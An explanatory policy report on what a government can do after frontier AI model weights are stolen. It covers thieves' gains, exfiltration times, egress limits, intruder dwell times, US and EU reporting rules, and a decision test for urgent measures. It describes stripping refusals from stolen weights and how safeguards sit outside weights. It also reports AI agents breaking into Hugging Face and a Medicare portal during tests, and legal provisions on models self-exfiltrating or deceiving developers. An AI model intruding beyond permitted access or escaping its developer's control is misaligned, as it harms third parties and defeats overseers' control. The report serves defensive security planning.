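# What a Government Can Still Do in the Hours After Frontier AI Model Weights Are Stolen

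## What is lost when model weights are stolen, and why can they not be recovered?

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it can do. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights or more, stored in ordinary files. Anyone with those files, suitable software and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's consent. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable current models) on protected systems and sell only access. Customers send questions over the internet, and machines the developer controls send back answers.

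If someone copies a model's weights, some measures the developer's home government can take, such as preserving evidence or warning the people the stolen model endangers, may lose most of their value within hours. Sanctions and prosecutions probably lose much less if delayed. How urgent each measure is depends on what the thief has gained and how much of it anyone can still take back.

### What the thief holds, and what is still missing

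In a study of how developers can protect model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) singled them out because they embody the computing power, training data and improvements in method that went into the model. It cited training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. A thief avoids those costs and, according to RAND, then needs only two more things. One is the computing power for inference, which means running a model after training. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The other is the architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together. An engineer can memorise that plan and leave with it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

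A price per token may slightly understate what a thief needs, because it assumes that someone already owns the right machines. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes the company's weights as running to several terabytes. Just loading a two-terabyte model takes at least 25 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and using it at any scale takes more. The thief also needs engineers who have done similar work before to write or adapt inference software for a model whose design the developer never published. These requirements would not stop a state or a large company, but they would slow down a small criminal group, which would have to rent the hardware and find the engineers.

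The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. While a model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and ban accounts. Many of these safeguards are programs separate from the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's second risk report, describes two models with identical weights: Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which it offers by invitation only because of its skill at hacking. They differ mainly in how many blocking filters surround them, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

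Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the model has been trained to refuse certain requests, but whoever has the files can train it to stop refusing. People already do this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Practitioners call the removal of refusals "abliteration", and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Refusals might be harder to remove from a closed model, since nobody outside the developer has practised on it, but there is little reason to expect that this would delay a thief for long.

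### Why nobody can take a copy back

Stealing model weights means copying them, so the developer's files stay unchanged and an inventory won't show a loss. Every copy, including a copy of a copy, works as well as the original, and finding one doesn't rule out others. The remedies for stolen money and uranium therefore don't work for weights. A bank can often trace stolen money through other banks' ledgers and have it frozen. A laboratory can weigh its remaining enriched uranium to measure the loss, and whoever finds the missing material has found all of it.

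Suppose the police seize a rented server and examiners confirm that the files on it match the developer's. This shows that the thief had the model, but the thief may still have other copies. To rule that out, investigators would need to know how many times anyone had copied the files before the seizure, and the person most likely to know is the thief, who has a strong reason to lie. A promise to delete the files is no more reliable. A criminal who has taken a ransom, or a foreign government that has agreed under pressure to destroy its copy, can keep another on a disk in a drawer, and an inspector would have to search every disk in the country to be sure.

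The one exception is the period after the files leave the developer's network and before the thief makes a second copy. Only one stolen copy exists then, so the theft may fail if someone finds and isolates the machine that holds it. Much of the case for acting quickly rests on this possibility. Even if the defenders isolate the machine, they cannot be certain that the thief had not already made another copy.

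RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The clear case is Meta's language model LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. Meta sent takedown notices, but these work only when a single host holds the file and can remove it. A torrent has no such host, and the notices could not remove copies already downloaded to private drives. The arguable case is a model from the French developer Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access.

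These precedents apply only partly to a frontier model of 2026. As far as is known, neither developer suffered a break-in; people entrusted with the weights seem to have passed them on. The files were also small by today's standards. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a cheap portable disk. A model of several terabytes would spread more slowly, and few of the people who received it could run it, but the copies would be no easier to recover.

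In 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. That incident is even weaker evidence, for two reasons. Source code is far smaller than weights, so it is easier to copy and share, and the tool contains no model, so anyone who has the code still needs a model to connect it to.

### Four kinds of theft

What a government can usefully do depends greatly on who took the weights. An intelligence service that steals a model covertly has the most to gain from keeping the theft secret. It will probably make few copies and keep them on networks beyond the reach of foreign courts and police, and it has the hardware and staff to use them. RAND describes the best-resourced state operations as rare, expensive and tailored to a single target, which is also why they are so hard to stop. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin,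 2026) reports that developers have begun recruiting from the intelligence agencies to counter state espionage, and cites the head of the intelligence company Strider, who says that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

Criminals want money, which they can get by selling the model or demanding a ransom for it. Either way they have to contact someone, so the theft is more likely to be discovered. But every sale creates another copy, and an extortionist whose victim refuses to pay may publish the files out of spite or to show the next victim that the threat is real.

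An insider, meaning an employee or contractor with permission to work near the weights, may not need to break in, so alarms designed to detect outsiders may not go off. The security experts RAND consulted disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the target company. What happens to the stolen copy depends on whom the insider works for, so an investigator who has found a disloyal employee may have found only one participant in a state operation.

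After a public leak, there is nobody left to negotiate with. Strangers hold an unknown number of copies, and no arrest changes that. The one advantage for defenders is that everyone learns of the leak at about the same time. The kind of theft can also change, as when criminals sell the weights to a state or an insider with a grievance posts them publicly. A government that establishes in the morning that it is dealing with a quiet theft therefore cannot assume that this will still be true by evening.

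Distillation, which is also called model theft, leaves the weights where they are. It means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Anthropic's definition of a distillation attack as the "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" to train a separate model. The new model gains some of the original's abilities, but the copying runs through the developer's own service, where the developer can notice it and make it harder. Anthropic estimates that a successful attack takes around 10,000 transcripts or more. RAND counts distillation among the ways of stealing weights because its study also covers imitation. American agencies took distillation seriously enough to accuse six Chinese companies of it in September 2026, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation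 Attacks* (2026) reports. But distillation happens gradually, so there is no single moment when the whole model is taken.

The other is unauthorised use of a model that still runs on someone else's machines, for example with a stolen password or access key. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec used a decoy server to catch attackers doing this. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) quotes Symantec's researchers referring to "the stolen model", though the attackers had taken only access to it. The owner can end this kind of theft by cancelling the key, but no developer can shut out someone who holds the weights. When contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it.

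### What a few months' lead is worth

If a thief could have waited and got an equally good model for free, the theft gains only the time in between. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. According to CBS News, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, says K3 still trails the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI, although it claims to beat some of them at particular tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's August report offers the opinion, without a test, that the open-weight GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. If that were right, stealing Mythos 5 would gain a thief very little, but Epoch's estimate suggests otherwise.

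Four months is short for many purposes but long enough to matter in computer security, where the party that finds a flaw first has the advantage. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start before it released a Mythos-class model to the public. In the project, selected organisations use such a model to find and repair weaknesses in critical software. A thief who takes the weights during that head start can search for the same weaknesses while the repairs are still under way.

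Encryption is another example. In December 2026, American officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software able to break certain encryption standards, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). The officials added that the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. Still, replacing the encryption in banks and government networks is slow, and an adversary with the same ability four months early could read messages that would later have been safe.

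The four-month figure may also understate what a thief can gain, because it describes only models that the public can use or at least test. Developers also hold unreleased models. Anthropic disclosed one of these, called Model 2, in August, and Mowshowitz thinks its theft would be "extremely bad". A rival developer could also use a stolen model to help build its own next one, and some of the advantage would then outlast the lag.

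The stolen model's lead over open models shrinks as they catch up. Most of the extra danger therefore comes in the first weeks and months, so a defender who learns of the theft late has missed the period when a warning would have been most useful.

### How well developers protect their weights

People in the field usually measure protection on a scale from RAND's study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to an armed break-in, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. The scale's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match those classes. A developer at SL3 can withstand attackers up to the third class, which includes capable hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees, and a developer at SL5 can withstand the best-resourced state operations. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected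 model against the top class, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, could not independently verify the report, and neither company responded immediately. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what protection against China would require. The remedies she named (cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and giving fewer employees access) would slow the companies' research, which partly explains why they have not fully adopted them.

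Anthropic's own documents are consistent with this rating, which helps because anonymous ratings deserve some caution and a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Anthropic uses its own scale, whose third level has the confusingly similar name ASL-3. Its February report says that ASL-3 protects the weights against most attackers outside governments. The report expressly excludes from this claim state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with state-scale resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone with standing access to the systems that process weights or the ability to request temporary access. The measures it lists are substantial. For instance, a second employee must approve any access to the weights, and an egress limit (a cap on how fast data can leave the network) makes copying out several terabytes slow and conspicuous.

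By August the exclusions had not changed. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the higher standard and that it expected the problem to grow. This is partly because barriers against distillation and anonymous use make it harder to get an unrestricted model by other means, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review, recorded no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The *Financial Times* report a year later assessed how well the companies could resist a theft and did not find that one had taken place, according to newmoney's Greek summary. The lack of a confirmed theft does not rule one out. A public leak or an extortion demand would be noticed, but a foreign intelligence service, or an employee working for one, would try to leave no sign.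 Anthropic says its defences are not designed to hold against such thieves.

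## When do the hours begin, and when does the government find out?

The hours a government has to respond usually begin when somebody notices the theft, and by then the thief may have had the model weights for weeks. It helps to distinguish four moments: when the thief starts copying, when the thief finishes, when the developer discovers the theft, and when the developer tells the government. File size and connection speed determine how long the copying takes. Discovery depends on how well the thief hides and how closely the developer watches. After that, when the government finds out is mostly up to the developer and its lawyers.

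The moments can also come in a different order. If an alarm goes off while the files are still being copied out, the developer can stop the rest from leaving. A government may learn of the theft before the developer does, for instance if one of its intelligence services spots the files on a foreign network. Discovery can also be gradual. An engineer may notice odd traffic on Tuesday, blame a misconfigured backup until Thursday, and have proof only the following week. This matters legally because some reporting deadlines run from reasonable suspicion and others from discovery.

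### How long the copying takes

The times below assume a model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, which makes one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the copying time. One trillion is a realistic number, as Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters and would take 5 per cent longer to copy. Developers of closed models mostly don't disclose their models' size, so outsiders can't calculate exact times for them, but Anthropic's "several terabytes" would take perhaps three or four times as long.

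The two right-hand columns assume that an alarm stops the copying six hours after it starts.

| Connection speed | Time to copy 1 TB | Copied after six hours | Still inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | everything | nothing |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | everything | nothing |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 27% | 73% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 2.7% | 97.3% |

A thief who copies at more than about 370 megabits per second will have the whole model before an alarm raised six hours after the copying starts. Data centres routinely have much faster connections, so without some deliberate restriction the copying will probably finish before anyone reacts.

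These are rough figures. Real connections lose some capacity to overhead, and a careful thief may copy slowly to avoid attention. A thief who can run programs inside the network might instead first round each weight to half a byte, which halves the copying time but makes the model somewhat worse. Larger models take longer to copy, which helps the developer. At 100 megabits per second, a four-terabyte model takes 3.7 days to copy, and the thief would have only about 7 per cent of it after six hours.

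### What an egress limit buys

An egress limit, which caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights, slows a theft. If the developer sets the cap at 10 megabits per second, a transfer that would have taken 13 minutes takes nine days. Such caps are feasible because a language model's normal output is tiny compared with the model. A thousand-token answer is about five kilobytes of text, so a one-terabyte model is as large as 200 million such answers.

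The cap has to apply to total traffic, since ten connections at 10 megabits per second each would carry the model out in 22 hours. It is also hard to apply without exceptions, because a company that runs a model in several data centres has to move the whole set of weights between them. A thief will look for a way to use those exceptions. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk.

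Even a cap without exceptions does little unless someone monitors outgoing traffic. Nine days is plenty of time if an unusual transfer sets off an alarm within hours, but not if the developer relies on noticing the intruder some other way, which typically takes two weeks, or about four months for spies (see the figures further down). Making one terabyte take 14 days to copy would require a cap of 6.6 megabits per second. Stretching that to 122 days would require a cap of about 0.76 megabits per second, roughly the speed of an early home broadband line.

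If the developer interrupts the copying, whether the thief can use the stolen part depends on what is missing. A large language model passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. A thief with only the first quarter of the layers can learn something about the model's design but can't get sensible answers from it. A copy that lacks only the last few per cent is more worrying. Researchers have cut layers out of open models to make them cheaper to run and found that some retraining restores much of the lost quality. A thief with enough hardware could try the same. Many large models also contain sets of interchangeable blocks, called experts, only a few of which work on any given word. Losing some of those would probably do less damage than losing whole layers.

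A developer that stops a copy at 30 per cent has probably protected the model, but it shouldn't assume so at 95 per cent. In both cases the thief may come back for the rest, so after closing the connection the developer still has to find out how the thief got in.

### Why the developer has to cut the connection

While the files are leaving, the people who can stop the transfer are the staff of the developer and of any cloud company that hosts its machines. They control the network equipment and can close a connection within minutes, without asking a court. They also know which large transfers are legitimate. Officials normally know neither the network nor its traffic, and a fast copy would finish before they found the legal authority and the right technician. The main exception is when the government notices the theft first, and then the useful thing it can do is call the developer.

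One argument against cutting the connection immediately is that it alerts the intruder, when investigators often prefer to watch for a while to learn which other machines the intruder controls. The amount stolen in the meantime depends on the speed of the connection. At 1 gigabit per second, the intruder can copy 7.5 gigabytes a minute, or 45 per cent of a one-terabyte model in an hour. At 10 megabits per second, an hour is enough to copy less than half a per cent. A developer with a tight cap on transfer speed therefore has time to consult the authorities before cutting the connection, but one without such a cap should cut it before calling them.

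### How long intruders go unnoticed

The most widely used figures on discovery come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median dwell time (the time between an intruder's entry and discovery) at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities, much as a spy might at an AI developer. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor, lasted 393 days on average.

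Victims first found evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of cases. Outsiders told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers did in 14 per cent. In ransomware cases, where the attackers want to be paid, they told the victims 44 per cent of the time. If a spy takes the weights, the developer or an outsider who happens to see the files would have to discover the theft.

These figures apply only roughly to the theft of weights. They come from targeted attacks that Mandiant itself investigated in 2025, across more than 16 industries. The sample leaves out undiscovered intrusions, which are likely to be the stealthiest, so the real figure for skilled spies is probably higher. However, dwell time starts at entry, and an intruder may need months to get from an employee's laptop to the weights. If the developer notices a day after the copying ends, the thief's head start is one day, even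 though the dwell time is long. For discovered intrusions, the figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on the delay between copying and discovery. A frontier developer with alarms on outgoing traffic should also detect a theft sooner than the average victim would, though perhaps not when the thief is one of the best-resourced states.

Even with these reservations, the espionage figure is bad news for anyone planning an emergency response. It is about four months, the same as Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. If a spy copied a closed model that was already publicly available soon after getting in, and went unnoticed for the typical time, the developer would discover the theft around the time others could download a comparable open model for free.

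The developer may also never learn when the copying took place. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days. If an intrusion is discovered after 122 days, the records of its first month are gone. Mandiant adds that some intruders delete logs and disguise changes to files, so victims who can't prove what left their network may have to assume the worst. The first report a government receives could well describe only a possible theft, with no dates.

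Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a partner. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the partner's tools during the break-in. A developer that catches a minor intruder therefore can't conclude that no one more dangerous got in.

### Who has to be told, and by when

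As of November 2026, no general American rule clearly required a developer to tell the government promptly after learning that its weights had been stolen, if the theft had not yet injured anyone. The table compares the four sets of rules that come closest.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does weight theft alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Theft of weights that leads to death or injury, and three other kinds of incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | No |
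| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same definition as California's | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having reason to believe in it; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days from awareness | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Yes, on the most natural reading |
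| US federal CIRCIA rule (not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incident, including a substantial loss of confidentiality | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency | Probably, if the final rule covers the developer |

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour notice requirement also applies only to critical safety incidents, so a developer does not have to report a theft to California until it has led to death or injury, however dangerous the stolen model is.

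The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", but the definition requires the model itself to have done something, such as helping to build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping its developer's control. A theft by a foreign spy therefore isn't reportable in California, even if the weights are worth more than the billion dollars in lost property that the definition requires, as a frontier model's might well be. Property can be intangible, but a person copying the files still doesn't meet the definition. A model that copied its own weights out of the company might meet it, so that theft could be reportable. The law also separately lists models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, provided that this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

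The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition word for word but sets a shorter deadline. The earlier wording went further. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, it covered a compromise or release of weights that was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. A National Law Review summary lists theft and unauthorised access to weights among the incidents covered. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, bringing key definitions into line with California's. The change makes compliance simpler for companies, but it removed what was probably the best American provision on stolen weights before it ever applied.

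Illinois has the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They wrote after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident that, in their view, these laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report. They object to the harm requirement because the government will already know about an incident that has killed people or caused enormous damage. They want model theft to be reportable whether or not harm has followed. If a full report would interfere with containing the incident, they would accept a simple notice first and the details later.

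Requiring companies to report confirmed copying of a frontier model's weights is unlikely to overwhelm a small state office, because there may never have been a confirmed case. Companies do face many attempted intrusions, which is a fair argument for setting a reporting threshold somewhere. A developer can also bind itself to report. California and New York both require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a written promise in that framework to report any theft of weights would be enforceable. In New York, the penalty for breaking such a promise is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for these companies.

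Europe has the clearest wording. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), lists exfiltration of model weights among the serious breaches that a developer must report within five days, even if it only reasonably suspects one. The first report should include the start and end dates of the incident, or the best available estimate. The scope is somewhat unclear because the five-day rule applies when the "involvement" of the model led to the breach. A developer could argue that a stolen model was not involved in its own theft, but the Code mentions both exfiltration and self-exfiltration, which strongly suggests that theft by others counts. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's briefing, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves open.

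CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the Code is also voluntary. It binds only developers that have signed it, and they report to Brussels. An American signatory might have to tell the EU about a theft without having to tell its own government. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share such information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements, but that step would add further delay.

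The federal rule in the table would help the federal government more. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties begin only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect. CISA missed its September 2026 target and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that it was still under review on 11 November, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that it will take effect in early 2027. Until then, CISA only encourages private companies to report.

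A substantial loss of confidentiality is one of the triggers for reporting under CIRCIA, and the theft of a frontier model's weights seems to qualify. Whether CIRCIA covers the developer is less certain. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) says that the 2024 draft would have applied to about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology. Companies and members of Congress objected that this was too broad, and the final rule may be narrower.

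Some developers already have other reporting duties. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* mentions that defence contractors with security clearance must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, and that listed companies must inform the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days of deciding that an incident is material. The contractor rule at least informs people who can act. A stock-market filing is a poor way to tell the government about a theft because it is public, and the thief can read it.

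Suppose the 72-hour federal rule were in force and a criminal copied a one-terabyte model at 1 gigabit per second on the day of the break-in. The copying would take 2.2 hours. If the dwell time were the median and the developer used the full 72 hours to report, the government would hear about the theft 17 days after it happened. With the median dwell time for espionage, it would hear after 125 days. Shortening the deadline to 24 hours, as some propose, would cut two days from either figure. That would help when the developer discovers the theft quickly, but better detection would help far more when discovery is slow.

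### Two incidents that governments could have missed

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal messaging system where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology, and took details of how the company designed its products, but apparently no training data or algorithms. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), which relays *New York Times* reporting, says that OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public, which learned of the breach more than a year later. OpenAI's reasons were that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be a private individual without ties to a government. OpenAI had not confirmed the account.

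None of the four sets of rules in the table applied in 2023, and California's and New York's would not require a report of the same intrusion today, since nobody took weights and nobody was hurt. It should worry a government that OpenAI's decision rested partly on the company's own finding about who was responsible. A company is badly placed to rule out a foreign state, which can work through a private individual or pose as one, while an intelligence service may have information that the company lacks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, argued at the time that a state such as China could have got into the same system just as easily. If a company reports only the intrusions it has already attributed to a state, the government will mostly hear about those in which the state hid its role badly.

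The other case involves an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September. The report therefore came 72 to 101 days after the agent gained access, and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out.

This case involved an intrusion by OpenAI's own agent, not a theft of weights. Being responsible for the intruder rather than its victim may have made OpenAI slower to report, but it should also have made the intrusion easier to discover. A report on 10 September would have missed a 72-hour or five-day deadline. It would also have missed California's 15-day deadline unless OpenAI found out in the last week of August. If a developer took equally long to report stolen weights, more than half of the four-month lead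 over open models would be gone before any official could act.

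## How can urgent measures be told from those that can wait?

A government that has just learned of a theft has more possible measures than people to carry them out, and someone will call each one urgent. Officials can decide which to take first by comparing how much less effective each measure would be after a delay with what they would learn by waiting. Waiting can help because the first account of an intrusion is often wrong, and some measures do a lot of damage when based on a mistake.

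### The test

A measure is urgent when the value lost by delay exceeds the expected cost of the error that delay would avoid:

V(now) − V(later) > (p(now) − p(later)) × C

V is what the measure achieves if officials have the facts right. p is the chance that it rests on a mistake, such as the wrong culprit or a theft that never happened, and C is the harm done by acting on that mistake. "Now" and "later" can be an hour or a month apart. V and C have to be in the same unit, such as dollars or points on a rough scale.

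The formula tests whether acting now is worth more than acting later. Acting now is worth V(now) − p(now) × C, and acting later is worth V(later) − p(later) × C.

Each measure has its own p. An order to keep a server's logs is sensible if someone probably broke in through that server, whoever it was. Sanctions on a state require evidence against that state, so p can be low for the order and high for the sanctions at the same time.

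The value of p can also fall within days. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not yet know which model powered the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had done it during a test, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. A government that punished a foreign state on 17 July would have had the wrong party, but an order to keep the logs would have been right whoever was responsible. Pardesi and Dey's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general later asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. After a theft of weights, p would probably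 fall more slowly, because a spy would not come forward as OpenAI did.

### Two cases with invented numbers

A preservation request is a legal demand that a service provider keep certain records until a court order to disclose them arrives. The table compares such a request with sanctions on a state suspected of the theft. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Value lost by delay | p now | p later | C | Expected cost of error avoided | Result |
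|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | 40 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | Act now |
| Sanctions on a state | 2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.25 × 100 = 25 | Wait |

A mistaken preservation request makes a provider store some files unnecessarily, but if officials delay the request, the provider may delete the records on its normal schedule. Waiting would make sense only if a mistake did more than 200 units of harm. Mistaken sanctions could bring retaliation from an innocent state and make the next accusation harder to believe, while the guilty state can still be sanctioned next month. To justify imposing sanctions at once, delay would have to do more than 25 units of harm, instead of the estimated 2.

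The case for delaying sanctions can end, though. If p has fallen to 0.05 and investigators expect to learn nothing more, the right-hand side is zero, and a further loss of even 2 units is a reason to stop waiting. Officials therefore need to repeat the test as the evidence changes.

### What the simple form leaves out

The test determines only when to act. A measure is worth taking at all only if V exceeds p × C. If V is 20 units, p is 0.3 and C is 100, the expected result is a loss of 10 units, so officials shouldn't take the measure now, even if they have no hope of better evidence.

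The simple form also leaves out the benefit lost when a measure is badly aimed. Sanctions on the wrong state do harm, and they also leave the responsible state unpunished. A fuller formula for a measure's value is (1 − p) × V − p × C. Suppose a measure is worth 100 now and 90 later, p falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and C is 20. Under the simple test, acting now is better, because waiting loses 10 in value and reduces expected harm by only 4. Under the fuller formula, acting now is worth 64 and acting later 79, so waiting is better. The simple form is therefore somewhat biased towards haste, which matters in close cases. It matters less for a measure that officials can easily repeat. If a preservation request goes to the wrong provider, they can send another to the right one the next day.

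### Where the idea comes from

The test adapts an idea from the economics of irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered developments that permanently destroy part of the natural environment. In their example, as retold by Sunstein (2008) in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the authorities can either preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve it, they can still allow logging later, but they cannot undo logging. If they may later learn more about the forest's worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value (or, in this literature, quasi-option value).

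Henry (1974) reached a similar conclusion in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who treat the average of the possible outcomes as certain will choose the irreversible course too often, even if they don't mind risk.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the benefit of waiting with a forest that could be preserved or farmed. After waiting, preserving the forest yields 320 units if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary, while farming the land yields 140 either way. A planner who waits can pick the better use in each case, which on average yields more than committing immediately to farming or to permanent preservation.

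Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applies similar reasoning to companies. A firm that spends money it can't recover gives up the chance to wait for new information, and should count that loss as part of the cost. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) explains that the two literatures define option value somewhat differently. Both still set a higher bar for irreversible steps than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits does.

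The closest precedent for the test is a rule in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). An investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the product of the probability that the next period will reveal the commitment to be a mistake and the expected size of that mistake. In the sanctions case, that probability is 0.25, the fall in p.

Bernanke also showed that uncertainty is no reason to wait if it won't shrink soon, and neither is the prospect of news that could only confirm the decision. Before postponing a measure, officials should therefore ask what they might learn that would make them regret taking it. Another of his results is that it can be right to start a project of small value today and postpone one of far greater value, so officials who rank measures by importance will sometimes get the order wrong.

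### Why an irreversible theft does not make every response urgent

The economists were writing about irreversible steps that the decision-maker might take. In a theft of weights, the thief has already taken the irreversible step, and no response can bring the copy back. A response is urgent if it can still prevent harm and the chance to do so is running out.

*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes a parallel case in polluted lakes, where trout die out as nutrients build up. If another species takes their place, the trout may not return even after the water is clean again. An authority may therefore be right to act early while it can still prevent lasting damage, but also right to do nothing once recovery is impossible.

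Isolating the machine that holds the stolen weights is most urgent while no other stolen copy exists. Warning the people who maintain vulnerable software can stay useful for longer, because they can still prevent attacks that haven't happened yet.

The responses can also be irreversible. A government can withdraw a public accusation against another state, but it can't make that state's leaders forget it. Sunstein points out that environmental policy often involves irreversible losses on both sides, since money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and some of the damage from climate change can't be undone. In a sense every loss is irreversible, but some permanent losses, such as losing a wisdom tooth, don't justify special precautions. Officials therefore can't decide how quickly to respond just because the theft is irreversible. They still have to estimate the losses from acting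 and from waiting.

### Can officials use the test in a crisis?

Nobody will know V, p or C in the first hours, and writing down 0.3 makes a guess look like a measurement. But officials need to know only which side of the inequality is larger. For the preservation request, the left side is 200 times the right, so an error by a factor of 100 wouldn't change the decision. For the sanctions, the right side is 12.5 times the left, which leaves less room for error. The test doesn't help much when the two sides are close.

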